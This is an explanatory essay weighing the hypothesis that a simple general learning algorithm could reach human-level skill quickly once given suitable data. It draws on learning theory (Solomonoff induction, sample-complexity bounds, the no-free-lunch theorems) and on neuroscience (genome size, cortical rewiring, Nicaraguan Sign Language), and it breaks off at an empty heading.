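# Could a simple general learner reach human-level skill quickly once it had the right data?

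## What is being claimed?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that deals with programs that learn skills from data rather than having every rule written by hand. A recurring hypothesis about it is that a general-purpose learning algorithm based on a few ideas might at first be bad at conversation or dealing with people, yet quickly reach human competence once it had suitable data. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) sketched an early version. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a modern one in *Foom & Doom 1*. He believes there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that today's large language models (the systems behind chatbots) do not have.

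People who argue about the hypothesis are often arguing about different parts of it. It contains four claims:

1. A simple general learning algorithm exists. A general learner is one that can acquire skills in many unrelated domains without anyone redesigning it for each. "Simple" means that a few principles suffice to describe it.
2. Few insights are missing. An insight is a new idea about how to build or train a learner, as opposed to more data, more computation or routine engineering. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length over this one.
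3. Suitable data can be had. Suitable data is experience that contains the signal a skill requires: examples, feedback, or practice with a way to tell success from failure.
4. The climb to human level is then fast.

Each of the four claims can fail while the others hold. A simple algorithm might exist but take another century to find. A laboratory might find it but have no way to give it practice at a skill such as diplomacy. Even with the algorithm and the data, the system might take twenty years to learn, as a person does. If each claim has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole hypothesis has about a 24% chance.

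The hypothesis is about the ability to learn, so the learner could start out quite ignorant. In Byrnes's example, it might know nothing about cryptocurrency and have to read up when someone asked. But nobody would need to adapt it to industrial design or robotics. A copy would work out the job for itself, much as a person operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot improves within a few hours.

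### Learning algorithms and trained models

A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns data into skill, and a trained model is the system it produces. In a neural network, the model is largely a long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for any given input. During training, the algorithm adjusts these numbers. The same algorithm, run once on chess games and once on French novels, produces two models, and neither can do what the other does. *Unifying Two Types of Scaling Laws* (2025) describes training as a search for one specific Turing machine, meaning one program out of all possible programs.

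Turing noted that a learning machine can seem paradoxical, because if its rules completely describe how it will react, learning shouldn't be able to change them. He answered that those rules stay fixed, while learning changes other rules of a "less pretentious kind" that hold only for a time. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws change under it.

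The hypothesis is about algorithms, but most of the evidence comes from models, whose skill depends on their data as well as the algorithm. A wasteful algorithm can produce a strong model if it has an enormous amount of data, while a good algorithm with little data produces a poor one. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet bases his definition of intelligence on this distinction. He defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, given what it started with and what it has experienced, and calls the skill itself "merely the output". A system with unlimited experience could be highly skilled at any number of tasks yet barely generalise. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) traces the same idea to an older phrase from psychology, "the capacity to acquire capacity".

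Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that make a learner prefer some generalisations from the data over others. A learner with the right bias for one domain can be very sample-efficient there and very inefficient elsewhere, so efficiency in one domain is weak evidence that a learner is general.

Current models get their skills in stages, of which pretraining is the first and largest. The model is trained on text cut into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t})$ for each token that might come next, as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) describes. The training algorithm then computes a penalty, $-\ln P$, from the probability the model gave to the token that did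 come next. If that probability was 0.5, the penalty is 0.69; if it was 0.01, the penalty is 4.6. The algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over a vast body of text, without anyone writing in rules of grammar. Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI researcher now at the company SSI, named two strengths of this method in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview published by Dwarkesh Patel. He said that there is a great deal of data and that nobody has to think hard about which data to use.

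Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand good answers to customers' questions. The arithmetic can be the same as in pretraining, but the model already knows the language and only has to learn which of many possible continuations its makers want. A model that picks up a legal style from 1,000 contracts also draws on everything it read before, so fine-tuning is easy to mistake for fast learning. Sometimes the extra training only brings out an ability the model already had, which researchers call elicitation. Developers now seek more and more of their gains in refinements after the main training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news story about an international scientific assessment of AI.

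Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with a score. The model receives a problem, takes perhaps thousands of steps and proposes a solution, which a person or a program then grades. In the basic form that Sutskever described to Patel, the algorithm uses that single grade as the training signal for every step, so it learns nothing until the attempt is over. A value function can let it learn sooner by estimating partway through how well the attempt is going, just as a chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong before the game ends.

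Scores carry little information. Turing pointed out that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments cannot receive more information than the number of them allows. For example, a pupil guessing a 100-word passage, with each word drawn from a vocabulary of 1,024, would need ten yes-or-no answers per word, or 1,000 in all, to learn what he could have read on the page. Whether data is "suitable" therefore depends on its form as well as its amount.

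### Three meanings of "quickly"

A learner can be quick in the sense of needing few examples, little computation, or little calendar time. Suppose one copy of a learner needs 10,000 hours of nonstop practice to acquire a skill. If 1,000 copies practise in parallel and pool what they learn, they need only 10 hours each. The learner is no more sample-efficient, because the copies still use 10,000 hours of experience in total.

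A different learner might need only 100 hours of experience. Sutskever gave Patel a human example: one student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while another practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Both men expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are like the first student, but more extreme. Suppose the 100-hour learner also uses 500 units of computation on each hour of experience, while the ordinary learner uses one.

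| Learner | Experience | Clock time | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ordinary copy | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours | 10,000 units |
| 1,000 ordinary copies, pooled | 10,000 hours | 10 hours | 10,000 units |
| One sample-efficient copy | 100 hours | 100 hours | 50,000 units |

The sample-efficient learner wins on experience, loses to the thousand copies on the clock, and comes last on computation. (The figures are invented, but nothing rules out such a pattern.)

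The table also makes the generous assumption that copies can pool their experience perfectly and without any overhead. If a thousand beginners each practise for ten hours and only then compare notes, their experience will mostly be the same. The copies would have to merge their learning as they practised, so that each one worked at the level the group had reached. If half of the experience were still redundant, the job would take 20 hours. Pooling still matters a good deal to supporters because people cannot merge their learning at all, so a surgeon cannot directly acquire what a colleague has learned from operating.

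Calendar time also includes the research needed to get the algorithm working, which comes before the training run. Byrnes forecasts at most about two years between the point where the new kind of AI seems irrelevant and the point where it far exceeds people, and this forecast is mainly about the research time.

### Turing's child machine

Turing came to the idea while looking for a faster way to program a machine than writing all the code by hand. His 1950 paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing guessed that a machine could play it satisfactorily with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, half of what he reckoned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would fill. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would produce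 roughly 1.1 billion digits in fifty years, so they might finish the job if "nothing went into the waste-paper basket".

Turing reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He therefore proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and he hoped that there was little enough mechanism to program easily. In an earlier report, *Intelligent Machinery*, he had suggested that the infant cortex is an unorganised machine which education organises.

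Turing presented these claims as hopes, and said at the outset that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. He had built one small child machine and taught it a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He left open whether the designer should make the child machine as simple as possible or build in a complete system of logical inference. He did not expect the first design to work. An experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another. This process would resemble evolution but be faster, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can also think of a remedy.

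Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child, which implies that it would need about as many examples. He did not estimate how long the teaching would take. He noted that machine parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but he treated this as a margin of safety against losses of speed elsewhere and did not claim that it would shorten the teaching. He was not very worried about data. He thought a machine without legs or eyes could still learn if it and its teacher could communicate in both directions, and he cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. Turing is therefore a precedent for the claim about a simple algorithm and, more loosely, for the claim that suitable data can be had, but not for the claim that the machine would reach human-level skill quickly.

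### What a poor performance shows

Turing proposed judging a child machine by teaching it and looking at the results. He also warned that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, which *Formal Raising* (2026) connects with the difficulty of understanding modern neural networks. Bad results could therefore have more than one explanation.

The weak learner in this claim is a new design, perhaps running in a toy simulation, that compares badly with any chatbot. It isn't one of today's language models, which already write fluently. Byrnes expects the algorithm he thinks is missing to look this weak until shortly before it matters.

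A simple general learner that falls short of human skill may lack only data. Nobody can work out the Finnish word for "dog" without encountering some Finnish. Much of social life consists of similar conventions, which even a very clever learner could not derive from chess positions. The history of language models also gives some reason for patience. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) counts two findings as scientific discoveries: that machines can master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules, and that generalisation improves in characteristic ways once a model passes certain thresholds of data and computation. Judging the method by models below those thresholds would have underrated it. But data and computation grew together, so this history cannot show that data alone was missing.

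Byrnes himself gives a good reason to suspect the algorithm. Children who grow up without exposure to a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language and with creoles. He predicts that a language model trained from scratch on data without any grammar would not start to produce grammatical language. This is a thought experiment, but the prediction is hard to doubt, since pretraining rewards a model for matching its data. Children evidently bring something that is absent from their data. The example does not settle whether this is a better general learning algorithm or an inherited inductive bias towards grammar, and only the former would support the hypothesis.

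Sutskever proposed a way to tell whether people learn quickly because evolution prepared them for particular skills or because they have a better general learning method. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare animals for seeing and moving, so people may learn those skills quickly because of what they inherited. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. If people learn those well too, he told Patel, they may "just have better machine learning, period". He thinks current models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

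The natural test for any particular machine is to hold its algorithm fixed and add the kind of data it lacked. A steep rise in skill would suggest that the lack of data was holding it back. If skill rises only slowly while people do well with a fraction of the same material, more data is probably not the solution.

### What would count against each claim

The existence of a simple general algorithm would look doubtful if every new domain kept requiring its own machinery. For example, a system that handled speech, chess and carpentry might have a purpose-built component for each and fail whenever engineers removed one. The long failure to find such an algorithm is weaker evidence against it. Byrnes concedes that inventions that could be extremely profitable seldom go undiscovered for years. But he replies that the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, had long gone unproved despite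 a million-dollar prize, and that confusion about causal inference lasted for decades before Judea Pearl and others cleared it up with a simple framework. These cases show that a simple idea can stay undiscovered for a long time, but they don't show that this algorithm exists.

If researchers listed the ideas behind a decade of progress and found hundreds, each worth a percent or two, then further progress would probably also depend on many small insights that are still missing. More direct evidence would be a promising new learner that repeatedly stopped improving and needed a new idea each time to continue.

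The claim about data would be weaker if a learner did well at skills that are easy to practise and score, yet stayed poor at skills like running a company, where results take years and people disagree about what success is. This would count against the claim only if practising related skills didn't help either, because a good general learner should be able to learn part of what it needs from them.

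The claim that a learner would reach human level fast can't be tested until "fast" is defined, and it could refer to the number of examples or to calendar time. Sutskever told Patel that human neurons may do more computation than people think. If they do, a learner could match people on examples and still need a great deal of hardware. On calendar time, the evidence against the claim would be a learner that was already general and impressive, had its data, and then spent many years below human level. Byrnes doubts that this will happen, because it would take a bottleneck that lets the learner impress everyone but that hundreds of person-years of work can't remove, and he cannot think of one. Slow feedback might be one. Someone learning to farm gets one harvest a year, and a thousand copies on a thousand farms would get a thousand harvests a year but would still have to wait a year to see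 the results of any change they made.

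## Can one simple algorithm learn anything, in theory?

A simple general learning algorithm exists mathematically if computation is unlimited, and it can be described in a paragraph. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published a method for predicting any sequence that a computer program could generate, whatever the sequence represents, but nobody can run the method.

### Predicting with every program at once

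Write the learner's experience as a string of 0s and 1s, which works for text, pictures and sound alike. The method, which Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007) describe in *Algorithmic probability*, then goes roughly as follows:

1. Take every program that some fixed general-purpose computer could run, and give a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$. This is the chance of producing that program by flipping a fair coin for each bit, so every extra bit halves the weight.
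2. Discard the programs whose output disagrees with the data so far.
3. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that print 0 next, and of those that print 1. The two totals, as shares of their sum, are the predicted probabilities.
4. When the next bit arrives, return to step 2.

Suppose there are only three programs, all shorter than real ones would be. The first prints zeros forever and is 3 bits long, the second alternates 0 and 1 and is 5 bits long, and the third prints 0101 and then ones forever and is 9 bits long. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/512. After a first 0, all three programs still fit the data, and the predictor gives a 79% probability to another 0. The next bit is 1, which rules out the first program. After 0101, the two remaining programs predict different fifth bits. The alternating program has 16 times the weight of the other, so the predictor gives a 94% probability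 to its next bit, 0.

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this predictor's errors add up to a finite amount. The data must come from a source that some program can describe, though the source may include randomness. Let $K$ be the length in bits of the shortest such program. At each step, take the difference between the predicted and the true probability of the next bit, and square it. The expected total of these squares over an endless sequence is at most

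$$\frac{K \ln 2}{2}.$$

For $K = 1{,}000$ this is about 347. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so on average the predictor can be that far off at most about 35,000 times in an infinite sequence.

The reason is easiest to see when the source has no randomness. The correct program starts with a weight of $2^{-K}$ and never drops out. The probability that the predictor gives to the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it gave to each correct bit, and this product can't fall below the weight of the correct program. But every wrong guess at least halves the product, because the correct bit must have had a probability of one half or less. With $K = 1{,}000$, the predictor can therefore make at most 1,000 wrong guesses, ever. (*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a looser limit of about 1.4 wrong guesses per bit.)

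Errors become rare quite fast by this standard. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that, for a source without randomness, the error at step $t$ is below $1/t$ at all but a vanishing fraction of steps. But the limit on the total error doesn't determine when the errors occur. For example, a program that prints a billion zeros and then starts alternating is short, and the predictor would give a high probability to the wrong symbol when the change came.

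"Quickly" here means with little data. Hutter and colleagues write that the method needs "only the absolute minimum amount of data". This slightly overstates the case, because $K$ depends on the programming language, and choosing a language is a way of choosing an inductive bias. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that changing the language changes the bound only by a constant. The method eventually succeeds even with a terrible choice, but the constant can be large. If a language needs a million extra bits to express the source, the limit of 347 becomes about 347,000.

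The guarantee is also weaker when the world is only partly regular. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) considers sequences in which a pattern fixes some of the bits and the rest can be anything. For example, every second bit might repeat the one before it. The errors on the predictable bits still shrink to zero, but the bound on their total grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program. (If the other bits came from coin flips, the ordinary bound would apply, because a program could describe the coin and the pattern together as one source.) The bound improves to polynomial if the pattern is a rule that classifies what has come before and runs within a fixed time limit. Much of what people learn looks partly regular in this way, including language, where grammar constrains a sentence but doesn't determine what the speaker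 will say.

No computer can carry out the method in full. A program that has printed nothing for a million steps may be stuck in a loop or about to print the next bit, and Turing proved that no general procedure can always tell which (the halting problem). We can run more programs for longer and keep adding up their weights, but we never know how much weight is still missing. An extension called AIXI also chooses actions, which a learner would need to do in most jobs, but no computer can carry it out in full either.

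### Learning from a finite list of rules

A more modest result avoids the halting problem. It concerns how many examples a learner needs when it has a finite set $H$ of candidate rules for answering yes-or-no questions, one of which is exactly right. The learner looks at $m$ examples and picks any rule that fits them all.

A bad rule, meaning one that is wrong more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, fits a single random example with probability below $1-\varepsilon$. It fits $m$ independent examples with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits everything is below $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

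$$m = \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The restriction to a finite set is milder than it sounds. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, point out that $H$ could contain every predictor that fits into a billion bits of C++, a common programming language. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the learner has a 99% chance of finding a rule that is right at least 99% of the time after this many examples:

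| Length of each rule | Examples needed | Rules to search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 bits | 1,850 | 1 million |
| 100 bits | 7,400 | 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 bits | 70,000 | 10³⁰¹ |
| 1 billion bits | 69 billion | about 10 to the power of 301 million |

Each extra bit in the rule requires about 69 more examples and doubles the number of possible rules. For 1,000-bit rules, that comes to about 70,000 examples, which is a modest dataset. The obstacle is the search, because a machine that tested a billion billion rules per second would need around 10²⁷⁵ years to test them all, and more examples would not shorten the list.

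The formula also assumes that the examples come from the same source as the cases the learner will meet later, which is often false outside a laboratory, and that at least one candidate is exactly right. If none is, the standard guarantee of coming within one percentage point of the best candidate requires about 14 million examples instead of 70,000.

Practical learning algorithms avoid going through a list of possible rules. The one used to train language models, for example, adjusts a single set of parameters a little at a time. Some families of rules have fast learning methods that provably work, but not every family can have one if modern cryptography is sound. A good cipher is a short program, yet an attacker without the key cannot learn it from any feasible number of examples. A practical general learner would therefore work only if the skills people care about are easier to find than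 a cipher key, which the theory doesn't guarantee.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved a group of results known as the no-free-lunch theorems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) observes that people often cite these theorems to argue that no general-purpose learning algorithm exists.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with an example about oatmeal. Each morning for three days, a learner predicts whether its oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier breakfasts turned out. There are eight possible histories. A learner is any fixed rule for going from past breakfasts to a prediction, so there are 128 possible learners. Each one makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes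 in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every learner is therefore right half the time. A learner that expects the oatmeal to stay the same does no better on average than one that expects it to change.

The inference to "no general learner" goes wrong because the average gives every history the same probability. If all eight histories are equally likely, the first two breakfasts carry no information about the third. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that this assumption amounts to saying that learning is impossible. Under that assumption, it isn't surprising that no learner beats another.

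A weaker result holds without that assumption. For any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. One example is a world where the truth is always the opposite of what the learner predicts. If a program can run the learner, a program can also generate that world. No program can compute what Solomonoff's predictor will predict, so no program can generate a world where it is always wrong. Any learner that engineers can actually build will therefore do badly in some situations where Solomonoff's predictor does well.

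These blind spots may not matter much, since few tasks consist of a copy of the learner with its answers reversed. A learner needs a bias that fits the world, and Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that a single bias, towards simplicity, fits much of it. Only about two in a million random strings can be shortened by even 20 bits, so a uniform average over all datasets is almost entirely an average over noise. Real datasets are often much easier to compress. The researchers used trained neural networks to compress the correct answers in several collections of images and tables, and most sets of answers shrank to well below the size of a plain encoding.

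They also tested whether a bias designed for one domain carries over to others. They fed networks built for images tables of data about things like airline delays and ad clicks, with each entry in place of a pixel. The networks still generalised, although the tables had no spatial structure. Language models, even untrained ones with random parameters, were also more likely to produce number sequences with short descriptions.

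This is good evidence that different domains share structure a single learner can use. It is much weaker evidence that such a learner could reach human level, because doing provably better than chance on airline delays is a low bar. People also tend to collect datasets where they expect to find a pattern.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer another answer, which supports the hypothesis less. They say that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that expresses assumptions about the problem. The algorithm can be generic because a person chooses suitable assumptions each time. This justifies the algorithm, but part of the generality comes from the person. A general learner has to work without that person, so it must either have one set of assumptions that works in every domain or find new ones itself.

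One algorithm could, in theory, learn anything by choosing among many specialised methods. Goldblum and colleagues show that a program that tries many learning methods and keeps whichever does best on held-out data loses little by having a long list to choose from. A large enough collection of specialised methods would count as general, but a few principles would not be enough to describe it.

### Chollet's definition

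Every learner needs a bias, so the designer may have built the skill in. A high level of skill is therefore poor evidence of a good learning algorithm. Chollet tries to correct for this by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill across a specified scope of tasks, given its starting knowledge and experience. His definition also accounts for generalisation difficulty, meaning how far the test cases differ from what the system has practised.

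For example, two chess programs might reach the same strength after 1,000 games each. If one started with a library of openings and the other with only the rules, the second would be more intelligent by this definition. The no-free-lunch theorems don't undermine the definition, because it compares learners over a stated range of tasks rather than every possible task. However, it ignores how much computation a learner uses. Solomonoff's predictor would presumably score extremely well even though it is impossible to run, so the definition covers "quickly" only in the sense of needing few examples.

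### Pinker's objection

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that the search for a general algorithm rests on a confusion. He defines intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment. The goal has to come from outside, and no physical system can know every law of its world, so he infers that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expects "just better and better gadgets" rather than a "wonder algorithm".

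Aaronson replied with a thought experiment: a simulation of Einstein's brain that runs a thousand times faster. Pinker answered that a constant speed-up hardly helps with an exponential search, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. He is right about the arithmetic, since a thousandfold speed-up lets a brute-force search handle rules only about ten bits longer. Aaronson pointed out that the simulation would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the space of theories, so the speed-up would multiply the effect of that talent rather than speed up a blind search.

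They agree on more than it seems, because both think the quality of the search matters most. Pinker's case is weaker when he infers that many goals require many intelligences. This fits trained models, since training a model to drive doesn't teach it to babysit, but the same learning algorithm can produce a model for each task. Goldblum and colleagues note that researchers once used separate hand-designed methods for text and images and now use the same kind of neural network for both.

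In a second exchange, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Machines can fly and machines can see X-rays, but they use unrelated technologies rather than a single "superpower" physiology. Aaronson replied that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have asked why one device would ever play music, keep a calendar and do difficult calculations, yet the general-purpose computer does all three. This shows that one mechanism can sometimes replace many, but it doesn't show that a general learner is feasible, because a computer only needs to follow instructions that a programmer has worked out, while a general learner has to work them out itself. Pinker's remark that successes in self-driving came from engineering aimed at that problem is a fair empirical point against the analogy.

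### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* and argue that even people are not general. They argue that evolution specialised people for surviving in the physical world, and that people seem general to themselves because they can't see their blind spots. For example, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is superb by human standards but much weaker than programs that are fairly easy to write. They propose aiming instead for a system that can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and can also do tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

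Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That seems right, and it would apply to any machine too. But the hypothesis only needs a learner that can handle the range of problems people can, and Carlsen's losses to computers don't shrink that range.

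The paper also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorems, and argues that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each of infinitely many tasks. These arguments count against a machine that must master everything in advance, but not against one that learns each task when it comes up, which is close to what the paper advocates. The paper differs from the hypothesis mostly in predicting that a system that concentrates on fewer tasks will do better at them than one that spreads its capacity. It also measures how soon a system adapts, whereas Chollet measures how much experience it needs, and copies that pool their practice adapt sooner without needing less experience.

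### How much the bias has to supply

Turing's limit on what a pupil can learn from rewards and punishments also applies to yes-or-no labels. A learner that starts with no preference among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules needs at least 1,000 labels to be certain of the right one. The data has to supply whatever part of a skill is missing from the learner's bias. If a better bias cuts the candidates to 2¹⁰⁰, the number of examples that is enough to learn from falls from 70,000 to 7,400, but no amount of data will find the right rule if the bias has ruled it out.

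In theory, then, a learner can be simple to describe, work in every domain with computable structure, and need few examples. But the theory doesn't provide a way to run one with a practical amount of computation. It also can't establish whether a bias described by a few principles would narrow the candidates enough in law, carpentry and diplomacy alike. That depends on how much structure those skills share, which researchers can find out only by testing learners on them.

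## Does the human brain show that such a learner is possible?

People learn law, carpentry and diplomacy with the same kind of brain, so a learner that general can exist. It is much less clear how simple the brain is, and how much of its skill comes from evolution rather than learning.

Byrnes argues for simplicity in *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks that the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, is a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts with random connections. Readers who doubt this should still accept, he argues, that the instructions for the whole brain fit in a fairly small genome, and that not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet this one design later invented farming, science and rockets without modification, and none of these has an obvious connection to life on the African savannah. Byrnes concludes that a powerful learning algorithm exists and is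 waiting for someone to work out. (Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of what the cortex's layers do, but the theories disagree and their simulations are toys.)

The human brain is evidence of quick learning only in the sense that it needs few examples. A person takes about twenty years to become a competent adult, and nobody is sure how much computation this involves.

### What fits in a genome

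The human genome is about 3 billion base pairs long. Each pair can take four forms and so carries 2 bits, which makes 750 megabytes in total. Only one or two percent of the genome, around 10 megabytes, codes for proteins, although some of the rest controls when and where cells make those proteins. A language model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, about 2,700 times as much as the whole genome.

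The brain's wiring would take up far more. The neuroscientist Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a full list of the connections would need

$$10^{11} \times 10^{3} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits},$$

or about 460 terabytes. This is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, few enough for its genes to fix nearly every one. Human genes can only contain rules for growing connections, and chance and experience have to settle the details.

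The genome can't contain most of what an adult knows, such as Portuguese verbs or the rules of tennis, because that knowledge is too recent or too local for natural selection to have put it there. The genome's size is a weaker reason, because knowledge may take up much less room than the brain's wiring. From memory experiments, the psychologist Thomas Landauer (1986) estimated in *How Much Do People Remember?* that people retain about a billion bits over a lifetime, which is about a sixth of what the genome can hold.

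The genome does have room for much else. Its 750 megabytes could hold the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* three times, going by Turing's estimate of the encyclopaedia's size. That is enough for biases towards particular generalisations, reward signals such as pain and the taste of sugar, and a schedule for growing each part of the brain. It may also be enough for some finished skills. Zador and his colleague Alexei Koulakov developed the genomic bottleneck algorithm, which compresses a trained network's connections into a much shorter description and then rebuilds a network from it. Even when the description was several orders of magnitude smaller than the original, some of the rebuilt networks performed nearly as well as the originals without further training.

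A small description can also be complicated. Suppose one percent of the genome describes how the brain learns. That would be 7.5 megabytes, or about 150,000 lines of code at 50 characters each. A team of engineers could write that much, but it is too much to count as a few principles. Genome size is also a poor measure of complexity. Zador points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as the human one. Its brain is presumably not 40 times as complicated.

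### The chimpanzee comparison

The human and chimpanzee lines split roughly six or seven million years ago. Their genomes differ at about 35 million single letters and by about five million insertions and deletions, most of which probably do nothing. The most obvious difference between the two brains is that the human one is about three times as large. This fits the idea that evolution enlarged a learner that already worked. Zador rejects much of the rest of the argument but agrees on this point, seeing no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamentally new principle that a mouse's brain lacks. He suspects the step from a mouse to a person is smaller than the step from the AI of 2019 to a mouse.

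If so, few insights may separate an artificial chimpanzee from an artificial person, but a chimpanzee is already a very advanced starting point. Evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years on vertebrate brains before the human and chimpanzee lineages split, and comparing the two species doesn't show how many separate mechanisms had accumulated by that point. A small genetic change can also have a large effect. If the cells that produce neurons all double twice more before they stop, the brain ends up with four times as many neurons.

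### One cortex, many jobs

The best evidence for uniformity comes from giving a piece of cortex input from a different sense. At MIT, Mriganka Sur's group operated on newborn ferrets, whose brains are still immature. The researchers removed the usual targets of the eye's nerve fibres and cut off sound signals to the auditory part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Fibres from the eye then grew into this part of the thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) reports that some cells there responded to lines at particular angles. These cells formed a map like the one in normal visual cortex, though less orderly.

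In *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* (2000), von Melchner, Pallas and Sur then tested whether ferrets could use these signals. They rewired only one side of each ferret's brain and trained the ferret to go to one spout when it heard a sound and to another when it saw a light, showing the light only to the normal side. When they later showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went to the spout for lights. The ferrets could also tell striped patterns apart with the rewired side, but less finely than with normal vision.

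Human cortex can also take on new functions. In *Functional relevance of cross-modal plasticity in blind humans* (1997), Cohen, Celnik and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the visual cortex of people who had been blind since early in life, which caused them to make mistakes reading Braille. In *Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults* (2011), Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues found that the visual cortex of people blind from birth also responds to spoken sentences.

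What a patch of cortex does therefore depends a lot on its input. But the patches may not be fully interchangeable. The rewired ferrets had poorer vision than normal ferrets, perhaps because auditory cortex is less suited to processing vision, although the makeshift route from the eye could also explain it.

Byrnes doesn't claim that the cortex is literally uniform either. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, which he revised in January 2026, he notes that most of the cortex has six layers while some older parts have only three, and that one study distinguished 180 areas. He regards these differences as different settings of one algorithm. The transition between three-layered and six-layered cortex is gradual, which would be odd if the two kinds worked in unrelated ways.

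Uniformity is also one of his reasons for thinking that the cortex starts untrained. Different parts of the adult cortex handle vision, movement and planning. If they all run nearly the same algorithm, their differences must come largely from what each part has learned. He adds an argument about the cerebellum, a separate structure at the back of the brain, where some 50 billion tiny neurons seem to mix their inputs partly at random. Later stages would have to learn how to use such a mixture.

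### A language that children made

Deaf children in Nicaragua gave researchers a rare chance to see what learners do when the data is missing. Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans grew up apart from each other and communicated with gestures they had invented with their families. New schools in Managua then brought hundreds of them together. The teachers tried to teach them spoken Spanish, with little success, but the children developed shared signs. Younger children who joined later turned these into a full language, Nicaraguan Sign Language.

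Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004) measured part of this change in *Children Creating Core Properties of Language*. They asked 30 deaf signers, who had joined the community in three successive periods, to watch a cartoon and retell it. In one scene a cat rolls down a steep street. Hearing Nicaraguans who told the story in Spanish gestured the rolling and the descent in a single movement, and the first group of signers usually did the same. The later groups usually made one sign for rolling and another for descending. Languages depend on splitting events into parts and recombining them, and no fluent signer had taught the children to do this.

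This supports Byrnes's claim that children do more than copy their data. But no child created the language alone. Deaf children without a signing community develop only fairly simple systems of gestures, and in Nicaragua each wave of children started from what the previous one had produced. Given time, a group of learners can evidently generate some of the data it needs.

Pupils who arrived as teenagers never became as fluent as those who arrived young. This is some evidence for an inherited bias towards language rather than a good general learning method, because teenagers are better than six-year-olds at learning most other things.

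### What is there at birth

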